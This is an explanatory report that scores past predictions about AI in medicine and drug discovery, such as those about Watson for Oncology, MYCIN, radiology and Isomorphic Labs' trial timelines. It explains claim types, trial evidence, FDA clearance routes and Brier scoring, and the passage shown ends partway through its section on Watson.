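# Past predictions about AI in medicine and drug discovery, scored against what happened

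## What was predicted, and how a prediction is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is software that does part of the work of diagnosing patients, choosing their treatment or finding new drugs. Since the 1970s, researchers, company executives, investors, consultancies and governments have publicly predicted what such software would achieve and by when. Many of the deadlines had passed by December 2026, so those predictions can now be scored.

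IBM's Watson for Oncology program suggested treatments for cancer patients. Andrew Norden of IBM said of AI tools for cancer care that "in five or 10 years, these tools will be ubiquitous" (interview in Becker's Hospital Review, *Can AI improve cancer care in remote areas?*). In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that medical schools and hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, because software would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten (later quoted in The New Republic). Chris Gibson, co-founder of the drug company Recursion, often predicted in the company's early days that it would develop 100 drugs in 10 years, according to Fortune (2025).

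"AI" has referred to three different technologies over this half-century, which Howell, Corrado and DeSalvo describe in *Three epochs of artificial intelligence in health care* (2024). In rule-based expert systems, programmers write down what specialists know as rules (if the patient has this infection and that allergy, suggest this drug). In deep learning, a network of many adjustable numbers learns patterns from examples, such as thousands of X-rays labelled with their diagnoses. Large language models, the best-known kind of generative AI, learn from huge amounts of text, and a user can switch them to a new task by typing a different instruction.

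### Five kinds of claim

Norden predicted how widely doctors would use a tool, while Hinton predicted a machine's skill and then said what should happen to a profession. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, argues that the forecast that AI would take over the diagnostic task lay within Hinton's expertise, but the advice to stop training people depended on many things outside it. Evidence that settles one kind of claim often doesn't settle another, so each prediction needs to be sorted by kind before it is scored. The right-hand column below applies this sorting to an invented program that marks possible tumours on lung scans.

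| Kind of claim | What somebody predicts | Invented example, all with a deadline of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A system will match or beat clinicians on a defined task | On the same 1,000 scans, the program finds at least as many tumours as radiologists do, with no more false alarms |
| Approval | A regulator will clear a device or approve a drug | The US regulator clears the program for sale |
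| Adoption | A tool will be in routine use | Half of all US hospitals run it on every lung scan |
| Employment | How many clinicians hospitals will need, train or pay | Hospitals employ a fifth fewer radiologists |
| Outcome | Lives saved, diseases cured or money saved | Fewer people die of lung cancer |

Suppose the program passes the first test easily. Of 100 scans that show a tumour, it marks 94 and radiologists find 88, with equal false alarms. The capability claim has come true, but the six extra patients benefit only if several other conditions are met. Their hospital must have bought the program, which requires a regulator's permission, a budget and somebody to connect it to the hospital's image store. A doctor has to look at the mark and believe it, which is harder if most marks turn out to be nothing. The patient then needs more tests, and may wait for them as long as everybody else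 does. Finally, the tumour has to be one that earlier treatment would cure. Some have already spread, and others grow so slowly that they would never have done any harm. If at least one of these conditions fails for each of the six patients, nobody lives longer, even though the program found more tumours than the radiologists did.

Some made-up probabilities show how the odds shrink with each step. Suppose the capability has a 90% chance of being achieved, clearance a 90% chance once the capability exists, wide use a 50% chance after clearance, and a measurable fall in deaths a 40% chance after wide use. The chance of all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 16%. A person can therefore be nearly certain about what the software will be able to do and still consistently expect no measurable fall in deaths.

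Employment is separate from this path. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of radiologists' time, according to an article by Deena Mousa that Gans cites, so a program that halved the time they spend on it would free about a sixth of their working week. A hospital could then cut posts or order more scans.

The five kinds do not always come in order. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, point to the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a dangerous reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals installed it, and it missed 67% of the patients who had the condition. An adoption claim about the program would have come true even though a capability claim would have failed. Some software needs no permission, because US law does not count every program that advises doctors as a medical device. Some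 predictions are also hard to sort. Gibson made an approval claim if by "develop" he meant "win approval for", but a company can also be said to develop a drug that never leaves the laboratory.

### Stored images and randomized trials

Most tests of capability use stored images. Researchers run the software on archived scans for which they already know the diagnosis, and usually report sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the software flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public summaries for 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. Only 305 summaries gave the timing of the data collection, and 83% of those used only past data. Such a test is a quick, cheap and decent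 way to settle a capability claim, but it cannot settle an outcome claim, however big the archive, because nobody's treatment changes during the test.

In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients get the tool, so the two groups should otherwise be alike and any difference in their later outcomes is probably due to the tool. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial of a real program similar to the invented one. At five groups of English hospitals, software analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by local doctors. On randomly chosen days it moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue for a radiologist's report, and on the other days it left the queue unchanged.

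The reports did come sooner, after a median of 34 hours instead of 47, but patients who went on to have a CT scan, a more detailed X-ray examination, waited a median of 53 days for it in both groups. Among the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer, diagnosis took 44 days with the reordered queue and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the cancers found with the reordered queue were no less advanced. Woznitza and colleagues suspect that the hospitals lacked the capacity to report on X-rays immediately and arrange the next test. Some of the same researchers had earlier run a smaller study in which radiographers, the staff who take the images, reported on them immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis in that study fell from 63 days to 32. The software ran in both groups of the newer trial, so the trial tested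 only the reordering, not whether AI helps a radiologist spot a tumour.

Tests of whether medical AI benefits patients appear to be uncommon. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, graded the published evidence for 173 products on the European market in March 2023. Their scale runs from technical feasibility and stand-alone accuracy, through effects on the radiologist's judgement and the choice of treatment, to patients' health and finally cost to society. They found no published evidence for 34% of the products, evidence only about feasibility or accuracy for 35%, and evidence at a higher level for 31%. Abulibdeh and colleagues found far less for devices with US authorization. They could link only 34 of 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as death or serious illness.

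The two counts probably differ more than the underlying evidence does. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trial numbers in the FDA's own summaries, so they could easily have missed trials that hospitals ran after a device went on sale. Antonissen and colleagues counted any study that compared radiologists with and without the software as higher-level evidence, even though such a study can use stored images. By either count, nobody has published a test of the outcomes patients care about for most of these products.

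### How a drug or a device gets permission

Drug developers face a harder test, with three phases of trials in people. FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes the phases as follows.

| Phase | People | Usual length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Safety and dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit, side effects | About 33% |
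| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits patients, rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

Multiplied together, these rough shares mean that 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs entering phase 1 get through phase 3. Fortune's estimate is one in ten, and estimates vary widely. Before applying to sell the drug, the developer must have adequate data from two large controlled trials, which compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. The FDA then approves or rejects it. The three phases alone can take six or seven years, after discovery and animal tests, so a promise of anything "in 10 years" leaves little room for delay.

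Most AI devices take an easier route to market. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three routes. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must show independently that the device is safe and effective. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. If a similar device is already on sale, the maker can use the 510(k) route and show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the old one. The FDA still reviews safety and performance data, but it judges the new device against the old one, and a device that passes receives "clearance" rather than "approval".

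Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorizations of AI devices up to the end of 2025, including 331 in that year. Of the total, 96.2% came through the 510(k) route. Predicting that the FDA will clear an AI tool for a given use has therefore been fairly safe for years, while predicting that it will approve a drug designed by AI has been much riskier, even though both count as approval claims. Lee and Youn also caution that "authorization is not adoption". Predicting clearance may not be as safe for the newest technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI by June 2026.

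### Calibration and the Brier score

Predictions that come with probabilities can be scored on calibration as well as on whether they came true. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often the predicted events happen, so that about 80% of the claims they make at 80% confidence come true. Weather forecasters were among the first to check their own calibration. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain by American forecasters. The forecasters were overconfident, since it rained only about half the time when they had put the chance at 80% or more.

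Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is how close the forecasts come to what happened, and with boldness, which is how close they are to 0% or 100%, whatever happened. (Meteorologists such as Wilson, in *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, call boldness "sharpness".) Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. Ann says 30% every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Bob says 100% on the three wet days and 0% on the rest, so he is calibrated, bold and accurate. Carl also says 100% three times and 0% seven times, but his three 100% forecasts fall on dry days, so he is as bold as Bob but neither calibrated nor accurate.

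Brier proposed a single number that rewards calibration and justified boldness together. In its usual modern form, for *N* predictions,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to prediction $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it came true and 0 if it failed. Lower is better. Bob scores 0, Ann 0.21 and Carl 0.60. (Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large.)

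Suppose a forecaster makes two predictions about medicine. The first, given a 90% chance, fails and scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The second, given 60%, comes true and scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The average is 0.485, much worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% to everything. Squaring the gap penalizes confident mistakes heavily. After that one failure at 90%, the forecaster would need three successes at 90%, each scoring 0.01, to bring the average for those four predictions below 0.25.

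The Brier score also rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system by sounding certain "is fooling nobody but himself". Suppose a forecaster believes that a drug has a 60% chance. Saying 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Saying 90% gives 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse because lower scores are better. In general, if $q$ is the real belief and $p$ the stated one, the difference adds $(p - q)^2$ to the expected score, which is zero only when the two agree.

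A forecaster can get a low score without any skill. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, someone who gives each of them a 10% chance will score about 0.09, even if they know nothing about chemistry or AI. That one in ten is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases. A forecaster of drug approvals shows skill only by scoring lower than someone who always predicts the base rate.

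## Collecting predictions and wording them as questions with answers

A Brier score or a hit rate (the share of predictions that came true) describes only the predictions that somebody chose to include. In 2026, choosing predictions about medical AI without bias is harder because the outcomes of the best-known ones are already public. Hinton's remark about radiologists, for example, is probably famous partly because hospitals still need radiologists. A collector who starts from remarks like that will find that forecasters are usually wrong, regardless of what other forecasters said.

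The best protection is for the collector to first choose where to look, then copy down every prediction found there, then write a resolution criterion for each, and only then look up what happened.

### How the design of a list sets its hit rate

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* is an online list of 23 claims, each by a different person. It includes only checkable claims about AI or automation that were made by notable people and whose deadlines had passed unmet by 28 August 2026. The hit rate is therefore zero, and would be zero even if the same people had been right about everything else they predicted. Keenable acknowledges this, calling the list a curated sample. Because each person appears only once, readers also can't tell someone who missed one deadline in fifty from someone who missed all fifty.

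Of the 23 entries on Keenable's list, 22 were too optimistic about timing, but this also follows mostly from the list's design. Only a person who says that something *will* happen by a date can miss a deadline. If a sceptic says that no regulator will approve an AI-designed drug before 2040, and one does so in 2031, the sceptic is wrong but has not missed a deadline. The one pessimist on the list, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argued that computers could not play competent chess and lost to a chess program in 1967. He is included only as a declared counterexample, so the ratio of 22 to 1 is not evidence that optimists are wrong more often than sceptics.

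In a ledger, forecasters grade all of their own predictions. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has ended each edition since 2018 with forecasts for the year ahead. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists 69 graded forecasts, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. Another nine forecasts have no grade yet. The hit rate for all 78 will be 42% if all nine fail and 54% if all nine succeed.

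However, the same page describes only 11 of the forecasts and presents ten of them as plain successes. Someone who collected the predictions from this page without checking the full scorecard would calculate a hit rate of 91%, when the forecasters' real rate is 48%.

A complete ledger can produce any hit rate from 0% to 100%, so the rate gives some information. It can still overstate the forecasters' skill, because they choose their own questions and, in this case, mark their own answers. One hit was the fairly safe prediction that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments. Another was that a leading AI drug-discovery start-up would go public or sell for more than $1 billion. Recursion listed its shares in April 2021 at a value of about $2.9 billion. That was a good forecast about investors, but it fits none of the five kinds of claim about medicine, and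 it came true without any drug reaching a patient.

### From a remark to a record

The collector should use a source that includes predictions whether or not they came true, such as every session on AI and health at the World Economic Forum in Davos over ten years, or the annual letters of five named drug companies. The collector then takes every statement that names an event and a deadline, including the dull ones that nobody remembers.

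Demis Hassabis, who runs both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, spoke at one such session on 21 January 2025. Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, set up Isomorphic in 2021 to design drugs with AI. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Folding Science / DAVOS 2025* (2025) contains many remarks about the future. Hassabis wanted to shorten the path from a biological target to a drug candidate from years to "maybe months or weeks". He said AI might eventually tailor a medicine overnight to one person's metabolism, and he dreamed of simulating a whole cell. He gave no deadline for any of these, but he did say that Isomorphic would "hopefully" have AI-designed drugs "in the clinical trials by the end of the year", and called this "the plan".

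Journalists reported that one sentence in several ways. Gulf News' *DeepMind expects clinical trials for AI-designed drugs this year* (2025), a Bloomberg story, quotes it almost as it appears in the transcript. But the story's opening says Isomorphic expected *research* on its drugs to begin that year, which had already happened, since the company had been designing drugs since 2021. Quartz's *Google-backed, AI-developed drugs are headed to trial by 2026, DeepMind CEO says* has "in the clinic" instead of "in the clinical trials", which means much the same. Ranger (2025), in *AI designed drugs in trials this year, says Google DeepMind chief*, quotes the word "hopefully" in the article but omits it from the headline. Someone who collected headlines would have recorded a more confident prediction than the one Hassabis made. A recording or transcript is the best source, and where only press reports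 survive, it helps to compare several.

The finished record is short.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Words | "hopefully" ... "in the clinical trials by the end of the year. That's the plan" |
| Date and place | 21 January 2025, Davos |
| Speaker | Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Isomorphic Labs |
| Stake | Runs the company, which raised $600 million from outside investors in April 2025 |
| Deadline | 31 December 2025 |
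| Kind of claim | Closest to an approval claim, since a trial needs a regulator's permission, but much easier to achieve than approval of a drug |

The record includes each forecaster's stake in the prediction so that someone can later check whether people with a product to sell predict worse than people without one. The stake does not affect how the prediction is scored.

### Writing the criterion

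The recorded words still leave room for argument. "Some" drugs could mean two or more. A drug might count as being "in" a trial when a regulator permits the trial, when the company registers it, or when the first volunteer takes a dose. "AI-designed" has no agreed boundary at all. A workable criterion has to settle each of these:

> By 31 December 2025, at least one person had taken, in a clinical trial, a drug whose molecule Isomorphic had designed with its AI software. The evidence is an entry in a public trial registry or a statement by a regulator or the company.

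When a prediction has two natural readings, this version of the question uses the one more favourable to the speaker, so one drug is enough for the prediction to count as correct. Sceptics' predictions should be read the same way. The favourable reading has little downside and makes a verdict of "failed" hard to dispute.

A good way to test a criterion is to invent borderline outcomes and check whether it settles them. If a regulator permits the trial in December 2025 but the first volunteer takes the drug in January 2026, the prediction narrowly fails. If Isomorphic's partner Novartis runs the trial with a molecule that Isomorphic designed, the prediction comes true, because the criterion doesn't require Isomorphic to run the trial. If Novartis's chemists designed the molecule and only used Isomorphic's software to check how well it binds, the prediction fails. Two people who apply the criterion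 separately should agree on all three cases. If they don't, the criterion needs another sentence, which is much easier to write fairly before anyone knows which side it will help.

The criterion must also specify what evidence counts, because some reports are wrong. An article on the website Pharmacally describes a phase 1 trial of an Isomorphic drug as "now underway in the UK". The company has announced no such trial, and pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) stated on 17 November 2026 that none of the company's candidates had yet entered clinical trials. If the criterion accepted any published report, a failed prediction could be scored as correct.

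### Marking the Isomorphic prediction

The prediction failed. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Isomorphic had yet to move a drug into clinical trials, and Garfinkle (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on his rush to ‘solve all disease’*, reported the same in late May. Since nobody had taken any of the company's drugs in a trial, the prediction would also have failed under a stricter or looser criterion.

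Hassabis's prediction counts as a miss even though he said "hopefully", because he named an event and a date, and the event did not happen by then. If a hedge excused a miss, hardly any executive's prediction could fail, because hardly any executive speaks without one. But the record should keep the word. Dropping it, as the headline did, is unfair because "hopefully" claims less than "certainly", and that difference should affect the size of the penalty once hedges are converted to probabilities.

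The reinterpretation is harder to deal with. In May 2026 Hassabis told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" and had been referring to pre-clinical trials, according to Quartz. Pre-clinical trials test a drug in the laboratory and in animals, before any person takes it. On that reading the prediction may well have come true, because Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company already had cancer drugs in pre-clinical trials.

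The evidence against Hassabis's account that he said the wrong word is stronger than the evidence for it. In its favor, people do misspeak on stage, and on the same day in January 2025 he told the Financial Times that "by the end of this year, we'll have our first drug", which could describe a molecule that has not left the laboratory. But later in the Davos session he said that researchers still had to check a model's predictions in "the wet lab, or do a clinical trial", so he was distinguishing clinical trials from laboratory work. In July 2025 Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, told Fortune (2025) that the next big milestone was clinical trials, "starting to put these things into human beings", and that the company was "getting very close". Hassabis's correction also came about 16 months after the remark and more than four months after the deadline.

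So a slip of the tongue looks unlikely, but the verdict doesn't need to depend on guesses about what the speaker meant. The rule is to score the words as listeners would have understood them at the time. If the speaker corrects a remark within days, the collector can use the corrected version. If the correction comes after the deadline, the collector notes it but doesn't change the verdict. The rule also protects forecasters, because a critic cannot decide afterwards that "in clinical trials" meant "approved".

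At Davos a year later, Hassabis said that Isomorphic expected its first clinical trials by the end of 2026, and Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported this as a delay. The new date counts as a second prediction and does not replace the first. If it did, a company that promised trials "by the end of the year" every January would never score a miss, and would score a hit if trials eventually began. If a trial starts by the end of 2026, the tally is one hit and one miss. The two predictions should count for less than predictions about two different companies, because they concern the same drugs and largely the same obstacles.

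Statements about the second date grew vaguer during 2026. In February, Fortune reported "hopes" for trials by the end of the year. In May, Quartz still gave the end of 2026 as the company's aim, but Hassabis declined to give Garfinkle a timeline and said only that several programmes were in pre-clinical work and going very well. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding. In the release, Hassabis spoke of "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials", but the company gave no date.

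On 5 December 2026, the second deadline was still 26 days away. The prediction looks likely to fail, but it stays open until the deadline passes. The criterion should also give a later date for checking the outcome, such as 31 March 2027, because a trial that begins in late December may not appear in a public registry until weeks later.

### A prediction that resists marking

Gartner, which sells technology research and advice to companies, claimed that by 2025 over 30% of new drugs and materials would be "systematically discovered" with generative AI. This claim is much harder to score than Hassabis's remark, although it looks more precise. It gives a percentage, a date and a named technology, but nearly all of its other words have at least two reasonable meanings.

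| Words in the claim | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Drugs that regulators approved for the first time in 2025 | Any molecule that a company named as a candidate in 2025 |
| New materials | Materials that somebody has made and tested | Structures that a computer predicts would be stable |
| Systematically discovered with generative AI | A generative model proposed the molecule or material, as part of the discoverer's normal method | Somebody used a generative model at some stage, if only to search the literature |
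| Over 30% | Over 30% of the drugs and over 30% of the materials | Over 30% of both added together |

On the strict reading, the claim failed by a wide margin for drugs, which is enough to make it false whatever happened with materials. If regulators approve 50 new drugs in a year, generative models would have had to propose more than 15 of them. Quartz describes a lung-disease drug from Insilico as the first AI-designed drug to enter clinical trials, in 2023, and it was still in trials in January 2025. Even if one or two candidates entered trials earlier, trials take so long that most drugs approved in 2025 must have entered them by about 2019, too early for generative models to have proposed nearly a third of them.

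The strict reading may also be unfair because of the timing. Drugs that could win approval by 2025 had to be in human trials years earlier, so anyone with a list of current trials could have seen that the prediction would fail on this reading. Gartner may have had an earlier stage in mind. If "new drugs" means drugs first given to people in a trial during 2025, the question is more sensible but hard to answer, because trial registries record what a drug is and who is testing it, but don't require the company to explain how it found the molecule. A researcher would have to ask every company and trust the replies, which may overstate AI's role because companies like to promote their AI to investors.

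The fully loose reading is worse because it allows almost any answer, and nobody counts how many chemists used a chatbot at some stage of a project. Combining drugs and materials also makes the percentage nearly meaningless. Suppose that in one year generative models propose 10,000 stable crystal structures, people find 5,000 materials by other means, and companies produce 50 new drugs without generative AI. The models' share is 10,000 out of 15,050, or about 66%. That is twice the predicted share, even though generative AI contributed to none of the drugs.

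The Gartner prediction therefore counts as "failed" on the strict reading and "cannot be decided" on the loose one. Anyone who computes a hit rate should publish it under both readings, along with the number of undecidable predictions, because leaving those out rewards vague forecasts. For example, if six of a forecaster's ten predictions are too vague to mark and three of the other four come true, the hit rate is 75% among the predictions that can be marked, but only three of the ten have been shown to be right.

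### Vague deadlines, conditions and advice

Many predictions have deadlines that need converting into exact dates. The rules for this should be set in advance and applied to everyone. For example, "by 2025" runs to the last day of 2025, and "a couple of years" means two. If a speaker gives a range, the scorer should use the end that favours the speaker. For an optimist that is the later end, so Norden's "five or 10 years" and Hinton's "five years or perhaps ten" both count as ten, although Keenable's list gives Hinton a deadline of 2021. For a sceptic who says that something is at least five or ten years away, it is the earlier end, five.

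"Soon", "eventually" and "in the near future" cannot be converted into dates, so a claim with no other deadline should stay out of the score, even if it has plainly come true. A claim that AI will someday do something can never be marked wrong, because there is always more time, so counting only the claims that succeed would inflate optimists' scores. Including claims that AI will never do something, which can only be proved wrong, would make sceptics look worse than they are. Dreyfus's view of chess was close to this kind of claim.

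Wishes need to be separated from expectations. In September 2025 Hassabis said he would "like to see" the time it takes to discover a drug fall to months "in the next couple of years", and added that this was possible. Bloomberg Government's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025) opens by reporting that, according to Hassabis, the technology "will soon" do this. His quoted words are weaker, because a person can want something and think it possible while expecting it not to happen. The January remark was only slightly different, in that it was about what Isomorphic would have by a given date, which was described as the plan. Reasonable people could classify these two remarks differently, so the hit rate is worth computing both with and without the borderline cases.

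A conditional prediction is scored only if its condition is met. Suppose an executive says, "If the regulator clears our program by 2027, half of all hospitals will use it by 2030." If the regulator refuses, the prediction is void, neither a hit nor a miss. The condition needs its own criterion, written at the same time as the main one. Keenable's list includes an example from outside medicine. In 1950 Alan Turing forecast how well machines would imitate human conversation by 2000, assuming a certain amount of computer memory. Computers reached that amount long before 2000 but did not perform as he expected, so the forecast counts as a miss. Conditions added after the prediction do not count, so a company cannot excuse a missed date by saying later that it had assumed faster regulators or more money.

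Advice is neither true nor false, so the collector cannot score it as a prediction. When a speaker mixes advice with a factual claim, as Hinton did, the collector scores the claim and records the advice without a score. Telling hospitals to stop training radiologists is not the same as predicting that they will, so the collector does not reword the advice as a prediction. Whether the advice was good is a separate question, which depends partly on the consequences of following it if it turned out to be wrong.

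## Diagnostic advisers from the 1970s to Watson for Oncology

The oldest prediction about medical AI is that doctors will routinely ask a computer what is wrong with a patient or how to treat them. By 1959 the psychiatrist Keeve Brodman, who led a team building a diagnostic program at Cornell, believed that interpreting symptoms could be "so completely defined that it can be carried out by a machine" (Greene and Lea, 2019, *Digital Futures Past*). Nine years later the physician Octo Barnett, who had worked on a large computing project at Massachusetts General Hospital, complained of an "awesome gap between the hopes or claims and the realities of the situation". His project's programs had worked only for days or weeks at a time, and only when the research staff ran them.

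### A forecast for the year 2000

In December 1970 the physician William Schwartz made a bolder forecast in the New England Journal of Medicine. In *Medicine and the Computer* (Schwartz, 1970), he predicted that by 2000 computers would mainly support doctors' intellectual work and sometimes "largely" replace it. He later restated the forecast, saying that computers would by then have "an entirely new role in medicine" as "a powerful extension of the physician's intellect".

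Schwartz's forecast is mainly an adoption claim, and a fair criterion for it might read:

> By 31 December 2000, doctors in ordinary practice routinely used programs that helped them diagnose patients or choose treatments, for tasks that computers were not doing in 1970.

The final condition is needed to exclude programs that read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Greene and Lea count these programs among the successes of the 1960s, so Schwartz can hardly have meant them by "an entirely new role".

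The forecast failed on this criterion. Several diagnostic programs existed by the 1990s, but few doctors used them routinely. In a 1994 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Berner and colleagues tested four of them on 105 difficult cases. The weakest program listed the correct diagnosis in 52% of cases and the best in 71%, but most of the other diagnoses they listed were irrelevant. Doctors widely used PubMed, the online index of medical research, but it was an extension of the intellect only on a very loose reading, because searching an index leaves the diagnosis to the doctor.

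Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, acknowledged that few if any programs were then advising doctors in practice. They still thought it "possible" that programs able to greatly assist doctors would be available by 2000, but "highly unlikely" that this would happen much earlier. The first prediction is almost impossible to mark wrong because of the word "possible", but the second could have been wrong and came true. Schwartz's 1970 prediction still counts as a miss, but he did better after 17 years of watching people try to build such programs.

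They attributed the delay mostly to the programs' limited capability. Rule-based programs became unpredictable as they grew, because each new rule could interfere with the old ones. Other programs compared a patient's symptoms with stored profiles of diseases, and performed poorly when a disease changed over time or when one illness altered the signs of another. The most ambitious of these was INTERNIST-1, which covered most of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test of the program on 19 published hospital cases with 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program found 25 of them, the patients' own doctors found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases found 35.

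### Why MYCIN did well in a test and never reached the wards

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, had the much narrower task of recommending antibiotics for serious infections. It used several hundred if-then rules. The program started from the decision it had to make, looked for relevant rules, and asked the doctor for the facts those rules needed. It then chose drugs to cover the likely organisms, allowing for the patient's allergies and other conditions. Nobody used MYCIN, but not because its advice was poor.

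In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave ten difficult cases of meningitis to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, two less senior doctors and a medical student. Eight outside experts rated their prescriptions and the treatment each patient had received, without knowing that one prescriber was a program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions as acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions also covered every treatable organism that the patients turned out to have.

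The test supports the claim that MYCIN matched specialists, but not that it beat them. MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, a trivial difference in a test with only ten patients. The blinding was still a major improvement over two earlier studies, in which experts who knew they were judging a computer approved about 75% of its advice. That result disappointed the developers, but according to *The Problem of Evaluation* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), the blinded study showed that 75% was better than Stanford's own specialists could generally achieve.

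*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, by two of MYCIN's developers (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), gives several reasons why the program never entered routine use. Most doctors seemed satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. A doctor who did want advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The developers also had trouble finding money to extend the program and had become more interested in new designs. Active research on MYCIN stopped in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge out of date.

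*Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, a much later workshop report, gives legal concerns as another reason. Yu and colleagues did list legal implications among their open questions, but Buchanan and Shortliffe do not mention them in their explanation. Buchanan and Shortliffe's account is probably more reliable because they made the decision.

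The same laboratory's next program, ONCOCIN, suggests that the developers had identified the problem correctly. It advised on chemotherapy for patients in research studies and replaced a paper form that doctors had to fill in anyway. Using it took five to seven minutes at a terminal. Doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in May 1981, though only on a limited scale.

### What IBM and its partners predicted

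Thirty years later IBM proposed another adviser on cancer treatment, this time for hospitals everywhere. Its Watson system beat human champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011 by finding answers in a large store of text. Seven months later IBM and WellPoint, a large US health insurer, announced that they would adapt it for medicine. The table applies the earlier rules to their main public statements and to later ones from IBM.

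| Date | Prediction | Kind of claim | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Products to "help improve patient care" for "millions of Americans" | Outcome | Cannot be decided, no deadline |
| September 2011 | A first system at several cancer centres early in 2012 | Adoption | Failed |
| September 2011 | Tests in clinical trials "soon" | None of the five | Cannot be decided, no deadline |
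| 2013 | Watson in use with patients within months | Adoption | Failed, if Forbes understood IBM correctly |
| 2017 | Advice on 12 types of cancer by the end of the year | Capability | Probably came true |

The promise to millions of Americans comes from a press release by WellPoint and IBM (2011). The Los Angeles Times' *IBM's Watson supercomputer to give instant medical diagnoses* (2011) presents the early-2012 date as definite, using the word "will", while California Healthline's *WellPoint, IBM To Collaborate on Diagnosis, Treatment App* reports only that WellPoint officials hoped to meet it. The prediction missed under either wording, because the companies did not announce their first commercial products until February 2013. eWeek's *IBM, WellPoint Developing Health Care Applications for Watson* (2011) reports the plan for clinical trials.

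The 2013 entry is the most poorly documented of the five. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* (2017), IBM declared that "a new era of computing has emerged" and gave Forbes the impression that patients would benefit from Watson within months. A journalist's impression is poor evidence of what a company predicted, so a stricter reviewer might exclude this entry.

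The modest 2017 prediction did much better. Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, then covered only seven types of cancer after nearly six years of work. IBM said it would cover 12 by December. By July 2018 the company was citing 13, according to Advisory Board (2018), although that doesn't prove that IBM met the December deadline.

Andrew Norden predicted that AI tools for cancer care would be ubiquitous within ten years. He left IBM in August 2017, so if he made the prediction while working there, the deadline could be as late as 2027. The disappearance of Watson for Oncology does not settle the prediction, because he was speaking of AI tools in general.

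### How Watson for Oncology chose a treatment

A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, or the hospital linked Watson to its medical records. When the user clicked "Ask Watson", the program listed treatments in three colours: green for recommended, orange for alternatives and red for treatments to avoid. It also displayed research articles about them. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought.

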